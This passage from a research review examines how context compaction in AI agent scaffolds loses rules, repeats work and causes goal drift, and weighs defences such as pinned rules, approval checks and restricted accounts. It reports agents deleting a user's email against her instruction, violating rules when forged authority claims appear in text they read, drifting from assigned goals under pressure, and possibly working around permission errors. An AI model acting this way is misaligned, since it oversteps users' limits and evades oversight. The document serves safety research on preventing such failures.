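Keeping a rule pinned in the agent's context might make it too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. He thinks a clearly stated rule helps the model tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Each group had only 84 sessions, so the safer conclusion is that pinning didn't make agents less likely to complete permitted actions.

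Putting the rule in the system prompt worked just as well, but chat users usually can't edit that prompt.

The most basic limit of pinning is that the scaffold has to recognise the rule. A preference that the user only implied is harder to pin than a sentence that can be quoted. If a small model does the recognising, it will miss some rules. The one that Wang's group used missed about 12% of constraints on actions.

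A pinned rule is also only text, so the model can fail to follow it. In the inbox experiment, the restated rule was the most recent thing the user had said, and agents still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen's sessions ended with a single tool call, while an agent working through a mailbox makes many, any of which could delete email. For long tasks, the 13% failure rate may be a better guide than Chen's 0%.

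Other people's text that an agent reads during its work, such as a web page or a document, can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule. In Chen's tests, this happened even with some models whose summaries usually kept the rule. Pinning prevented those violations, but when the context included false claims of authority to change the rules, violations rose from 0 to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as coming from the operator reduced violations only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator needs a way to give instructions outside the text the model reads, because a model can't reliably distinguish a real instruction from a forged one when both arrive as text.

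### Approval checks outside the model

An approval check doesn't depend on what the model has in its context. The scaffold's settings list the actions that need permission, and compaction can't remove anything from that list. The scaffold compares each tool call with the list before running it. If the call matches, the scaffold shows the user what the agent is about to do and continues only if the user agrees. Developers can build such a check with Claude Code's hooks.

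The agent in the inbox experiment had no such check, and its deletion tool ran as soon as the model called it. With a check, every deletion would have waited for an answer, both in the 30 sessions where the rule was left to the summary and in the 13 where the user had restated it. This is an inference from how the check works, and none of these studies tested it. According to Verkkouutiset, OpenClaw didn't require approval for its actions at the time of Yue's report, and its creator, Peter Steinberger, described building more safeguards as his most important task.

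An approval check has to cover the method the agent uses. Yue's agent was writing command-line commands rather than using a dedicated deletion tool. There are many ways to delete an email from a command line, and a check that looked only for a tool called "delete" would have missed them all. The scaffold could require approval for every command, but someone who has approved fifty harmless searches may not read the next request carefully. Giving the agent read-only access to the email account would have been simpler, and it would have been enough because the task was only to make suggestions.

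Someone also has to set up the check in advance. Yue stated her rule in a sentence partway through a conversation, and nothing turned it into a setting. Pinning works better for rules like this, and for rules that no program could easily check, such as restating the user's question before answering.

Compaction can also remove the rule from some of the checks meant to enforce it. Chen points out that systems for enforcing rules while an agent runs tend to be built on the assumption that the rule is still present when the agent acts. If a second model reviews each action but reads the same compacted history, it is no more likely than the first to have the rule about the billing tables, so it needs its own copy.

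An operator can both pin every rule that the scaffold can recognise and reserve approval checks for the few actions that would be hard to undo. In the database migration, the operator could also give the agent an account that can't write to the billing tables. If the summary at step 54 then dropped the rule, an attempt to change those tables would fail with an error. The agent might mistake the error for a fault and look for a way around it, so the account shouldn't be able to change its own permissions either.

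## Repeated actions and forgotten goals

If a summary leaves out work the agent has already done, the agent may repeat it, and if the summary misstates the user's request, the agent may finish the wrong job. Researchers have tested repetition fairly directly, on small models and on some of the newest ones. There is much less evidence about forgotten goals, and most of it comes from experiments in which the goal was not at risk of being lost.

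### Telling a loop from a justified retry

A loop is a repeated tool call with the same arguments that returns the same result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, turn this into a test that a program can run on an agent's log. If aₜ is the tool call at step *t* and oₜ is its result, the signature of the step is

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. Step *t* is a looping action if xₜ is identical to the signature of any earlier step. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

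A repeated call counts as a loop only if it also returns the same result, because repeating a call is often sensible. An agent that checks a server, restarts it and checks it again makes the same call twice but gets a new result the second time. In one recorded loop, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid searched for an unvisited server and got the position "3,0". It later ran the same search twice more and got the same result, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

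The test can misjudge a step in either direction. An agent that asks twice whether a long job has finished, and gets "still running" both times, counts as looping even if waiting was reasonable. An agent that repeats a search in slightly different words doesn't count as looping.

In these tests a loop only wastes a step, but elsewhere it could do damage. In the database migration, running an import script twice might insert every row twice, and the script might print the same message both times.

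### Loop rates with and without compaction

The main experiment used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had up to 30 rounds for each of 300 tasks. Once the history passed the compaction threshold, the scaffold kept the system prompt, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the same model. The summary prompt included instructions to record exact values and the actions the agent had already taken.

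| History available to Qwen3-8B | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summaries, threshold of 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summaries, threshold of 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summaries, threshold of 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 65.3% |

Every row used the same model and tasks, so the difference comes from how the scaffold handled the history. Task success also fell, from 31.7% with the full history to 25.1% with the 4,096-token threshold. Exact loops rose from 6.6% of all actions to 24.8%, while near-repeats, such as calls with slightly different arguments, became less common.

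These thresholds are tiny compared with those of Salle and colleagues, who compacted at 160,000 tokens or more, about 39 times the main setting here. The full-history runs averaged only about 24,000 tokens, so an operator using a current commercial model would have had no reason to compact them. The experiment shows that compaction can cause loops, but it doesn't show how often that happens at ordinary settings, where compactions are rarer but each replaces far more history.

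The effect also depends on the model. Under the same 4,096-token threshold, the loop rate rose from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B barely changed, at 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

For Google's Gemini models, the researchers lowered the threshold to 1,400 tokens because those models finished in fewer tokens. Their headline comparison has Gemini 3.1 Pro looping 2.9 times as often with compaction. It sets all the full-history runs against only those summarised runs that were long enough to compact, and long runs contain more loops anyway. An appendix compares the same tasks:

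| Model | Tasks compared | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Each figure comes from one run per task, and the rise for Flash-Lite is small enough to be due to chance. Even this comparison may slightly exaggerate the increase, because looping makes a run longer and therefore more likely to reach the threshold for inclusion in the table. Across all 300 tasks, where run length doesn't affect inclusion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%.

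### Removing the record of a single call

To find out why compaction leads to loops, Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 points from compacted CodeGym runs, each just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of the context at each point, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Because the versions differed only in that record, this is the clearest evidence that losing a record of work causes the agent to repeat the work.

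At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 43.3% of samples with no record of the call, 16.5% with a one-line note in the summary, and 15.3% with the original record. A summary that mentions a call therefore seems to protect against an immediate repeat about as well as the original record does.

Adding information about past actions to summaries did not clearly change how often agents looped. The researchers tried summaries with a trace of every executed call, a warning about past actions or a ledger of what the agent had tried. Between 52.0% and 62.7% of these runs looped, compared with 57.3% with ordinary summaries. Searching the old history for relevant steps worked better, at 42.7%, but that was still well above the full-history rate.

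Part of the explanation may be that small risks add up. If an agent had an independent 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 15 steps, about 40% of its runs would contain a repeat. The record of a call also becomes less effective at preventing repeats over time. Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken right after making it, but in 16.5% of samples taken at the point where it had actually looped, even though the record was still present.

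In the logs, 25.2% of runs with summaries repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim, close to the 29.0% of full-history runs that looped. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. So the model loops fairly often even without compaction, and most of the looping that compaction adds comes from the scaffold removing the records of earlier calls.

The paper also gives a formal account of the problem. The model acts on a compacted context rather than the full history, and two different histories can produce the same context. If the agent has already taken an action in one history but not in the other, the model cannot determine from the context whether taking it now would be a repeat. Suppose that, given the context, every working action after the first compaction has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. An agent that averages at most ε repeats per task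 can then average at most ε/δ such actions. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 1, the limit is five. To repeat itself less, the agent must either get better information about its past or take fewer working actions.

### Whether stopping the loops helps

Runs with loops fail more often. Across two Qwen and four Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. A hard task could easily cause both loops and failure, so these figures don't show that the loops caused the failures.

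The researchers tested a scaffold that blocks any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. It cut the loop rate among executed calls to 5.7%, but Qwen3-8B solved 25.3% of tasks, almost exactly as many as before. The agent still proposed old calls in 71.3% of tasks, so the scaffold mostly replaced wasted calls with blocked ones. This model seems to loop largely because it has no better next step.

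DeLoop, the researchers' own remedy, trains the model on its mistakes:

1. The compacted agent works through training tasks, and a program flags the looping actions.
2. For each one, the program finds the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call.
3. Training then makes the model more likely to choose that later action, and less likely to choose the looping one, when it has the history from just before the loop.

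Nobody has to label the runs as successes or failures, and 83% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed.

After training, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but its success rate barely changed, at 25.9%. Success rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, so these larger models regained most of what they had lost to compaction. Gains of seven points on 300 tasks are suggestive rather than conclusive, but finding them in both models strengthens the evidence.

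A low loop rate doesn't prove that an agent is better, though. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained version was much more likely to end the task (24.0% of the time instead of 3.6%). A variant with a higher learning rate reduced loops to 0.7%, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks. Training also reduced useful re-checks, meaning repeated calls that returned something new, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, so an agent trained this way might be slower to notice that a server had come back online.

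Giving up early doesn't fully explain the trained model's shorter runs. On 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of runs. The untrained model had the same success rate on those tasks but took 13 steps, so its extra steps didn't improve the result. The trained model also looped less at every stage of a run, which shorter runs alone wouldn't explain.

### Repetition in the newest models

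*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 tasks that required finding answers in files, databases, documents and the web. It sorted the models by how they behaved without any help. "Investigators" look at the data before answering, "premature answerers" often reply without using a tool, and "early stoppers" look but tend to give up.

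In their version of compaction, the agent rewrites a working memory after every step instead of waiting for a threshold. The memory lists the goal, what the agent has done, the values it has computed with their evidence, and what remains open. The table shows the change when the researchers turned this on.

| Group | Models | Accuracy, in points | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −2.0 | 1.22 times |
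| Premature answerers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | 1.37 times |
| Early stoppers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | −1.2 | 1.77 times |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but repetition rose in all three groups. The share of runs with no repeated action fell by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This measure counts any identical action, even one that produced a new result, so it includes some justified retries and isn't comparable with DeLoop's loop rates. Still, the problem doesn't seem to be confined to small models.

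The groups repeated themselves for different reasons. Early stoppers mostly fetched things again because a rewrite of the memory had dropped them, the mechanism DeLoop's deletion test isolates. In 81% of their repeats, premature answerers were re-checking a result that was still in working memory. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. It answered in five to seven calls without compaction. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call but kept verifying it for about 300 more actions.

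Sourati and colleagues attribute this to the model distrusting its result. DeLoop's formal account suggests another explanation, which neither group tested. With a full history, a model that has run the same check ten times has ten identical results in its context. If the agent instead rewrites its memory after a check and the text barely changes, the model starts the next step from nearly the same context and is likely to make the same choice again.

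Looping was also more common on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. On the benchmark of business questions over company tables, 42% of its runs with compaction reached 100 model calls, compared with none without it. A run's length without compaction predicted looping fairly well, but the agent's usual habits predicted it no better than chance.

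Keeping some information outside the working memory seems to help. Compaction increased the share of GPT-5.5's runs with 100 or more calls by 10.7 percentage points, but by 1.6 points when agents also had a description of the data that the rewrites couldn't change.

Because the tasks, tools and prompts stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of this kind of compaction. But rewriting the memory after every step is extreme. An agent that compacts once every 50 steps has far fewer chances to lose a record, and can read its recent checks in full between compactions. The average effect on accuracy was small, but accuracy fell by 3.3 points where the full-history prompts exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, which is closer to the conditions under which operators usually compact.

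### What counts as a forgotten goal

An agent that repeats a search still has its goal. An agent has forgotten its goal when its context no longer contains the objective, or contains a wrong version of it, and the agent works towards something else. Other failures can look similar from outside but have different causes. In the invented examples below, the user has asked the agent to move every table to a new server.

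| Failure | What has gone from the context | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten goal | The objective | The summary describes the task as fixing a broken script, and the agent stops once the script runs |
| Lost side constraint | A limit on how to do the task | The agent moves the tables but alters the billing data |
| Lost progress | The record of finished work | The agent copies the customer tables a second time |
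| Goal drift | Nothing | The agent has spent 100 steps speeding up slow queries, and carries on doing that instead of moving tables |

In a real case from the previous section's inbox experiment, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete emails. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Goal drift with the full history present

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose goal stayed in the system prompt. Each agent managed investments in a simulated financial firm, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, it received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more profitable rivals, but no instruction to change its goal. In others, the system prompt instructed it to pursue profit for a while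 and then return to reducing emissions.

To measure drift, the researchers calculated φ, the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks under normal conditions and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. A separate score measures the agent's failures to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds.

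All four models drifted to some degree. With an ordinary prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent's goal was profit and it was pressured to cut emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift for every model. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not buy unsuitable stocks more often than in its baseline in any of the 240 runs that required it to switch goals. Some of those runs began with 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took up more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. These models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer ones.

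The researchers tested whether agents drift because the goal is too many tokens back. If so, any filler of the same length should have the same effect. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they filled that phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. They conclude that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

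If that explanation is right, compaction might reduce drift, because it removes the actions the model would otherwise copy. But it could also preserve the drift if the summary described the agent's strategy as buying profitable stocks. The main experiments had no compaction, so they didn't test either possibility. The goal was in the system prompt, which scaffolds usually keep, so compaction wouldn't normally have removed it.

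### Shorter memories and missing plans

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, comes closer to testing how much history an agent needs. Its agents run a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that even capable models can fail catastrophically on the benchmark over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

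We would expect the opposite result if agents failed mainly because they had too little history to remember what they were doing. The agents with small memories weren't compensating with notes, since all three versions used the memory tools about equally. But the comparison covers one small, older model, and the scores measure business success, so an agent could score badly while still remembering its goal.

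A plan is different from a goal, since it records how the agent intends to get there, but losing it could also leave an agent without direction. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Each of four methods had 150 runs:

| What the agent kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
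| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Chen, Singh and colleagues cite Mehta and Datta's work as evidence that removing plans sharply hurts performance, but its current version doesn't support that. Dropping old messages also removed everything the agent had found and done, and putting the plan back didn't help. The more likely cause is that the agent lost its record of progress, such as which cupboards it had already searched. Mehta and Datta also say that the drop can't be attributed to the missing plan. They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error, but a gap of 35 points is too wide to plausibly be chance. Their description doesn't establish whether the scaffold kept the task statement, so the agent may have failed some tasks because it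 forgot the goal.

A separate experiment measured how much a plan affects the model's internal state. The researchers replayed the same actions and results with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, then compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They calculated the difference as 1 − cos(h₁, h₂), which is zero when the two states point in the same direction. The average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

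The measurement does not show that a scaffold can safely delete a plan after two steps. Both versions of the history included the agent's first action, which followed from the plan, so both still contained some of the plan's content. With Qwen3, a model that reasons before acting, the difference grew over the run instead of shrinking. The measurement also does not show whether the agent would have acted differently. In another test of 30 tasks, Mehta and Datta repeatedly put the plan back into the context, and the number of solved tasks changed by at most one.

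### Fixed goals and changing goals

Salle and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed goal usually survives compaction. Summaries of real coding sessions kept nearly all the feature requirements. Benchmark scores that did not penalize rule-breaking also held steady through repeated compactions, which would be unlikely if the agents had forgotten what they were building.

None of the experiments on loops or drift contradicts this. But they couldn't have found much evidence of forgotten goals, because DeLoop's scaffold always kept the task, Sourati's working memory had a place for the goal, and Arike's agents had their goal in the system prompt. The clearest effect of compaction in these studies is lost progress rather than forgotten goals.

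When a user changes the goal during a session, a scaffold that always preserves the opening message keeps the old goal word for word but relies on the summary to preserve the change. For example, the user might first ask the agent to move every table, then say at step 40 that only the customer tables are needed. Developers in the recorded coding sessions often corrected their agents, so revisions like this are probably common. None of these studies measured how often an agent returns to the old goal after compaction.

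## Whether the scaffold setting is a separate cause from the context limit

The simpler view is that lost rules and repeated work are side effects of the context limit. If models accepted unlimited text and used all of it well, nobody would need to compact. On this view, a risk assessment has to record which model the agent runs on, and the compaction settings are only the operator's way of working around that model's limit.

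The argument for treating the settings as a separate cause has three premises:

1. An operator can change when and how the scaffold compacts while the model, and so its context limit, stays the same.
2. When the operator does this, failure rates change.
3. The amount of text the model has to read doesn't explain the change.

If all three are true, a risk assessment needs to consider the scaffold setting separately, because two agents with the same model and task but different settings could fail at different rates.

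An operator can change the compaction threshold without changing the context limit, since the threshold is a line in a settings file. But many scaffolds tie the threshold to the limit by default. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes reactive compaction, which starts when the context nears the model's token budget, from periodic compaction, which starts after a fixed number of turns or tokens. Switching a reactive scaffold to a model with a different limit therefore also moves the threshold, so a fair test has to use the same model and vary the threshold.

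### Changing the threshold while the model stays the same

Salle and colleagues ran such a test in OpenCode with six compaction thresholds. The table gives the average number of compactions per run across their benchmarks.

| Threshold (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 180,000 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
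| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 320,000 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged no more than one compaction per run at any threshold, so its results are uninformative.

The number of compactions rises much faster than the threshold falls. If an agent produced the same amount of text at every setting, cutting the threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 would multiply compactions by about 2.4. They actually increased by a factor of about 7 for Opus, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 36 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Rounding explains some of this, because a run that ends just short of the threshold counts as zero. The Codex average at 160,000 also has a margin of error of 17, because a few very long runs dominate it. But the agents probably did more work when they compacted more often. The Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time re-running the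 same tests and re-reading files, although an agent that loops for some other reason would also compact more.

The extra compactions didn't lower the scores of Opus and GPT-5.4, the two models with limits of about a million tokens. Each model's score was about the same at every threshold, and GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. On PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold, 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, level with the other two models. Each score comes from only about six runs, but the improvement held at all three higher thresholds, so chance is a less likely explanation. Its scores were flat on ProgramBench and varied too much on PostTrainBench to show whether the threshold mattered.

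If failure means a low score, the setting clearly mattered for one of three models on one benchmark. Other kinds of failure changed more. Qwen3-8B's loop rate more than doubled as the threshold fell in the DeLoop experiment, and models in Chen's benchmark began to break rules only after compaction. Both tests compacted at far fewer tokens than Salle's group did, so they support the premise for harsh settings, but it is less certain for ordinary ones.

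An operator can also change how the scaffold manages context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. With about 128,000 tokens of material to read, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of tasks in a plain scaffold and 36.0% with compaction. It solved 49.3% when it could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, which keeps most of the raw output out of the context. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% in the plain scaffold, 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent scaffold and 49.3% with Anthropic's version of the programming feature. Each figure comes from only 75 runs, so GPT-5.2's small drop with compaction is not evidence that compaction hurts, and only a gap as wide as Claude's, from 34.0% to 49.3%, is at all convincing.

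### Whether the amount of text explains the change

Compaction removes specific information, but it also shortens the context, which should help because models tend to do worse on long inputs. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at the higher compaction thresholds, where its context could grow to 380,000 tokens, or 95% of its limit. If the amount of text had been the problem, it should have done worse.

For rule-breaking, Chen separated the two effects by giving GLM-5.1 three versions of the context before the same kind of forbidden request:

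| What GLM-5.1 had in its context | Violations |
|---|---|
| The full history of 5,900 tokens, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary without the rule | 60% |
| The same summary with the rule put back | 0% |

The two summaries differ only in whether they include the rule, so its absence must have caused the violations. The model also followed the rule with the longest context and broke it with a much shorter one, the opposite of what a length effect would produce.

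Chen concludes that this rules out a general decline with length, but it does so only for a history of 5,900 tokens, which is tiny for a working agent. At 100,000 tokens, GLM might have broken the rule even if it was still in context. Chen also removed the rule from the summary by hand, whereas GLM's own summaries usually kept the rules in his main test. The 60% therefore measures what GLM does once a rule is gone, not how often its summaries drop one.

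Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, looked at task success instead, with nine mostly small or older models. In three of the four task types, the model had to carry out a series of operations that depended on one another, such as updating several account balances. Some runs kept the full history, while others kept only recent turns and a record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one.

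The models with less to read declined faster. But these tasks had at most 32 short steps, probably too few for the full history to hurt performance. The result shows that discarding useful history does harm, but not how much harm a very long history does. Mittal attributes the decline mainly to the number of steps. That effect is hard to isolate in ordinary runs, where more steps also mean a longer history and more compactions.

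### Swapping the summariser

An operator can change which model writes the summary without changing the model that acts on it. Chen tried every pairing of three models on the five company rules. Each row in the table is one summariser, and each column is one acting model.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
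| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Within each column, only the summariser changes. GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Its context limit and its tendency to follow a rule it could read stayed the same.

Both the summariser and the acting model affect how often the rules are broken, though Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model doesn't. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in 5 of 15, a gap too wide to be due to chance. Violation rates range from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, when pooled across acting models, and from 29% to 56% depending on the acting model, when pooled across summarisers. Smaller differences between individual pairings mean little with 15 runs in each. For example, Claude's rates of 47%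 with its own summaries and 33% with DeepSeek's differ by only two runs.

### Differences between models

The threshold can be a cause of failure even if it hardly affects Opus and badly affects GPT-5.3-Codex, because the effect of a cause can depend on other conditions, such as the model. Ice on a road causes more crashes among cars with worn tyres, and both the ice and the tyres contribute to those crashes.

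The objection is weaker because the model's context limit doesn't seem to be the relevant property. GPT-5.3-Codex has the smallest limit of the three models, but all three compacted at the same thresholds, so the smaller limit didn't make Codex compact any earlier. Salle and colleagues offer two other explanations. Newer models may write better summaries and more easily work out where they were in the task afterwards, or models built for a million tokens may have had more training on continuing after a compaction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but both concern how well a model copes with compaction rather than how much text it accepts.

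### Models trained to work with compaction

Training could shrink the effect. Besides the systems described earlier, Salle and colleagues mention AgentFold, in which the agent learns to condense its own history as it works. They also mention that DeepSeek's developers have compared compaction strategies for keeping a model working past its limit. If most models learned to condense their history well, the threshold might no longer affect task success. It would probably still affect whether models keep to side constraints, unless developers also rewarded them for doing so.

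Training could also tie a model more closely to one scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 49.3% of tasks with Anthropic's version of the programming feature and 40.0% with the version Zeng and colleagues built. They suspect Anthropic's version is closer to the one used in Claude's training. The nine-point gap could be chance. But if they're right, a model trained for one way of compacting might do worse under another, and an operator who changed the developer's settings would take on more risk.

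Joint training also makes it harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long agent tasks, lists this among the field's open problems.

### Larger context limits

Compaction may become rare as context limits grow. Opus averaged less than one compaction per run with a threshold of 380,000 tokens, on tasks with time limits of 6 to 10 hours. If the threshold were 90% of a million-token limit, most of those runs would presumably never compact.

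Token totals can make the need for compaction look greater than it is. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one programming benchmark. That total probably counts the history again each time the model rereads it. If so, the average prompt was about 52,000 tokens and the last one perhaps twice as long. Both would fit easily within a one-million-token limit.

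Larger limits only help operators who let the context fill up, though, and cost and delay are reasons not to. Operators may also set longer tasks once there is room for them. When compaction happens late, the summariser has far more to condense, and CONPACT found that summaries of longer histories keep fewer constraints. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that researchers increasingly see context management, rather than raw length, as the main obstacle on long tasks. Its evidence is a proposed scaffold design, so the review is better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what makes agents fail.

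### Rules that weaken without compaction

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. If that happens often, compaction may only be removing rules that the model had already stopped following.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured this in scripted debugging sessions with no compaction. At turn 2, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Some turns later, the user asked for a full report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number in every report.

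Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the results for individual rules fit this pattern only partly. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed the ban on the word "however" in every report and the ban on the first person in 97%. Most of its decline came from the bans on bullet points and code blocks. Qwen 3.5 declined just as steeply on bullet points, but it also failed to end its responses with a required fixed tag more than half the time at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout.

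There are other reasons to interpret the bullet points cautiously. Long reports lend themselves to bullet points, and once a model has used them, it has an example in its history to copy. Gamage also didn't test whether other rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, would weaken at the same rate. Still, the sessions peaked at about 35,000 tokens, so at least some rules can weaken long before the context is full.

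Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded the context with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding, although its limit is 2 million. The changes in refusals are less useful here. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok's fell from about 80% to either about 10% (according to the paper's abstract) or half its original level (according to its results section). Refusing a harmful request depends mostly on training, so these shifts aren't the same as forgetting a user's rule.

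The tests by Zeng and colleagues show the decline in newer models. The table gives the share of tasks solved as the agent had to read more material.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

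Length explains only part of this decline. When a history exceeded the model's context limit, the scaffold dropped the oldest part. Opus has a limit of 200,000 tokens, and its runs averaged 433,000 tokens at the 128,000 level, so truncation caused some of its decline. Gemini 3 Flash gives clearer evidence of the effect of length, because its limit was about ten times the length of its average run at that level and its accuracy had still fallen by two thirds. Even in that case, the added material also made the tasks harder by requiring more work.

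### How the two causes interact

In the clearer of these cases, the models failed with much of the context window unused. They failed because of the amount of text in the context, which the operator controls through the compaction threshold. The decline with length therefore makes that setting more important.

Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose between two responses, which allows a rough comparison of the two effects. Burying the rule at the start of a long history seems to have done at least as much damage as then removing it. Compaction can do more damage to a model that follows buried rules well.

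Raising the threshold therefore reduces one risk but increases the other. Gamage recommends restating the rules regularly, or ending the session or resetting the context before prohibitions become unreliable. For Mistral's bullet points, that would be at about 15,000 tokens. But a reset also deletes the rule, so it helps only if the scaffold puts the rule back afterwards.

Some safeguards work against both problems. The scaffold in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) stores an obstacle's position outside the context and checks the planned route before a robot arm moves. The check works the same way whether the model's warning about the obstacle is 300 steps back in the context or no longer there.

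The limit and the setting are distinct causes, but they aren't independent. The full history of the invented database migration would have fit within the model's limit, so all five compactions were the operator's choice. A migration twice as long would produce 1.8 million tokens, which would exceed the limit, and the scaffold would have to discard something whatever the operator preferred. The settings would still determine how often the scaffold compacted the history, what it removed and which model wrote the summary.

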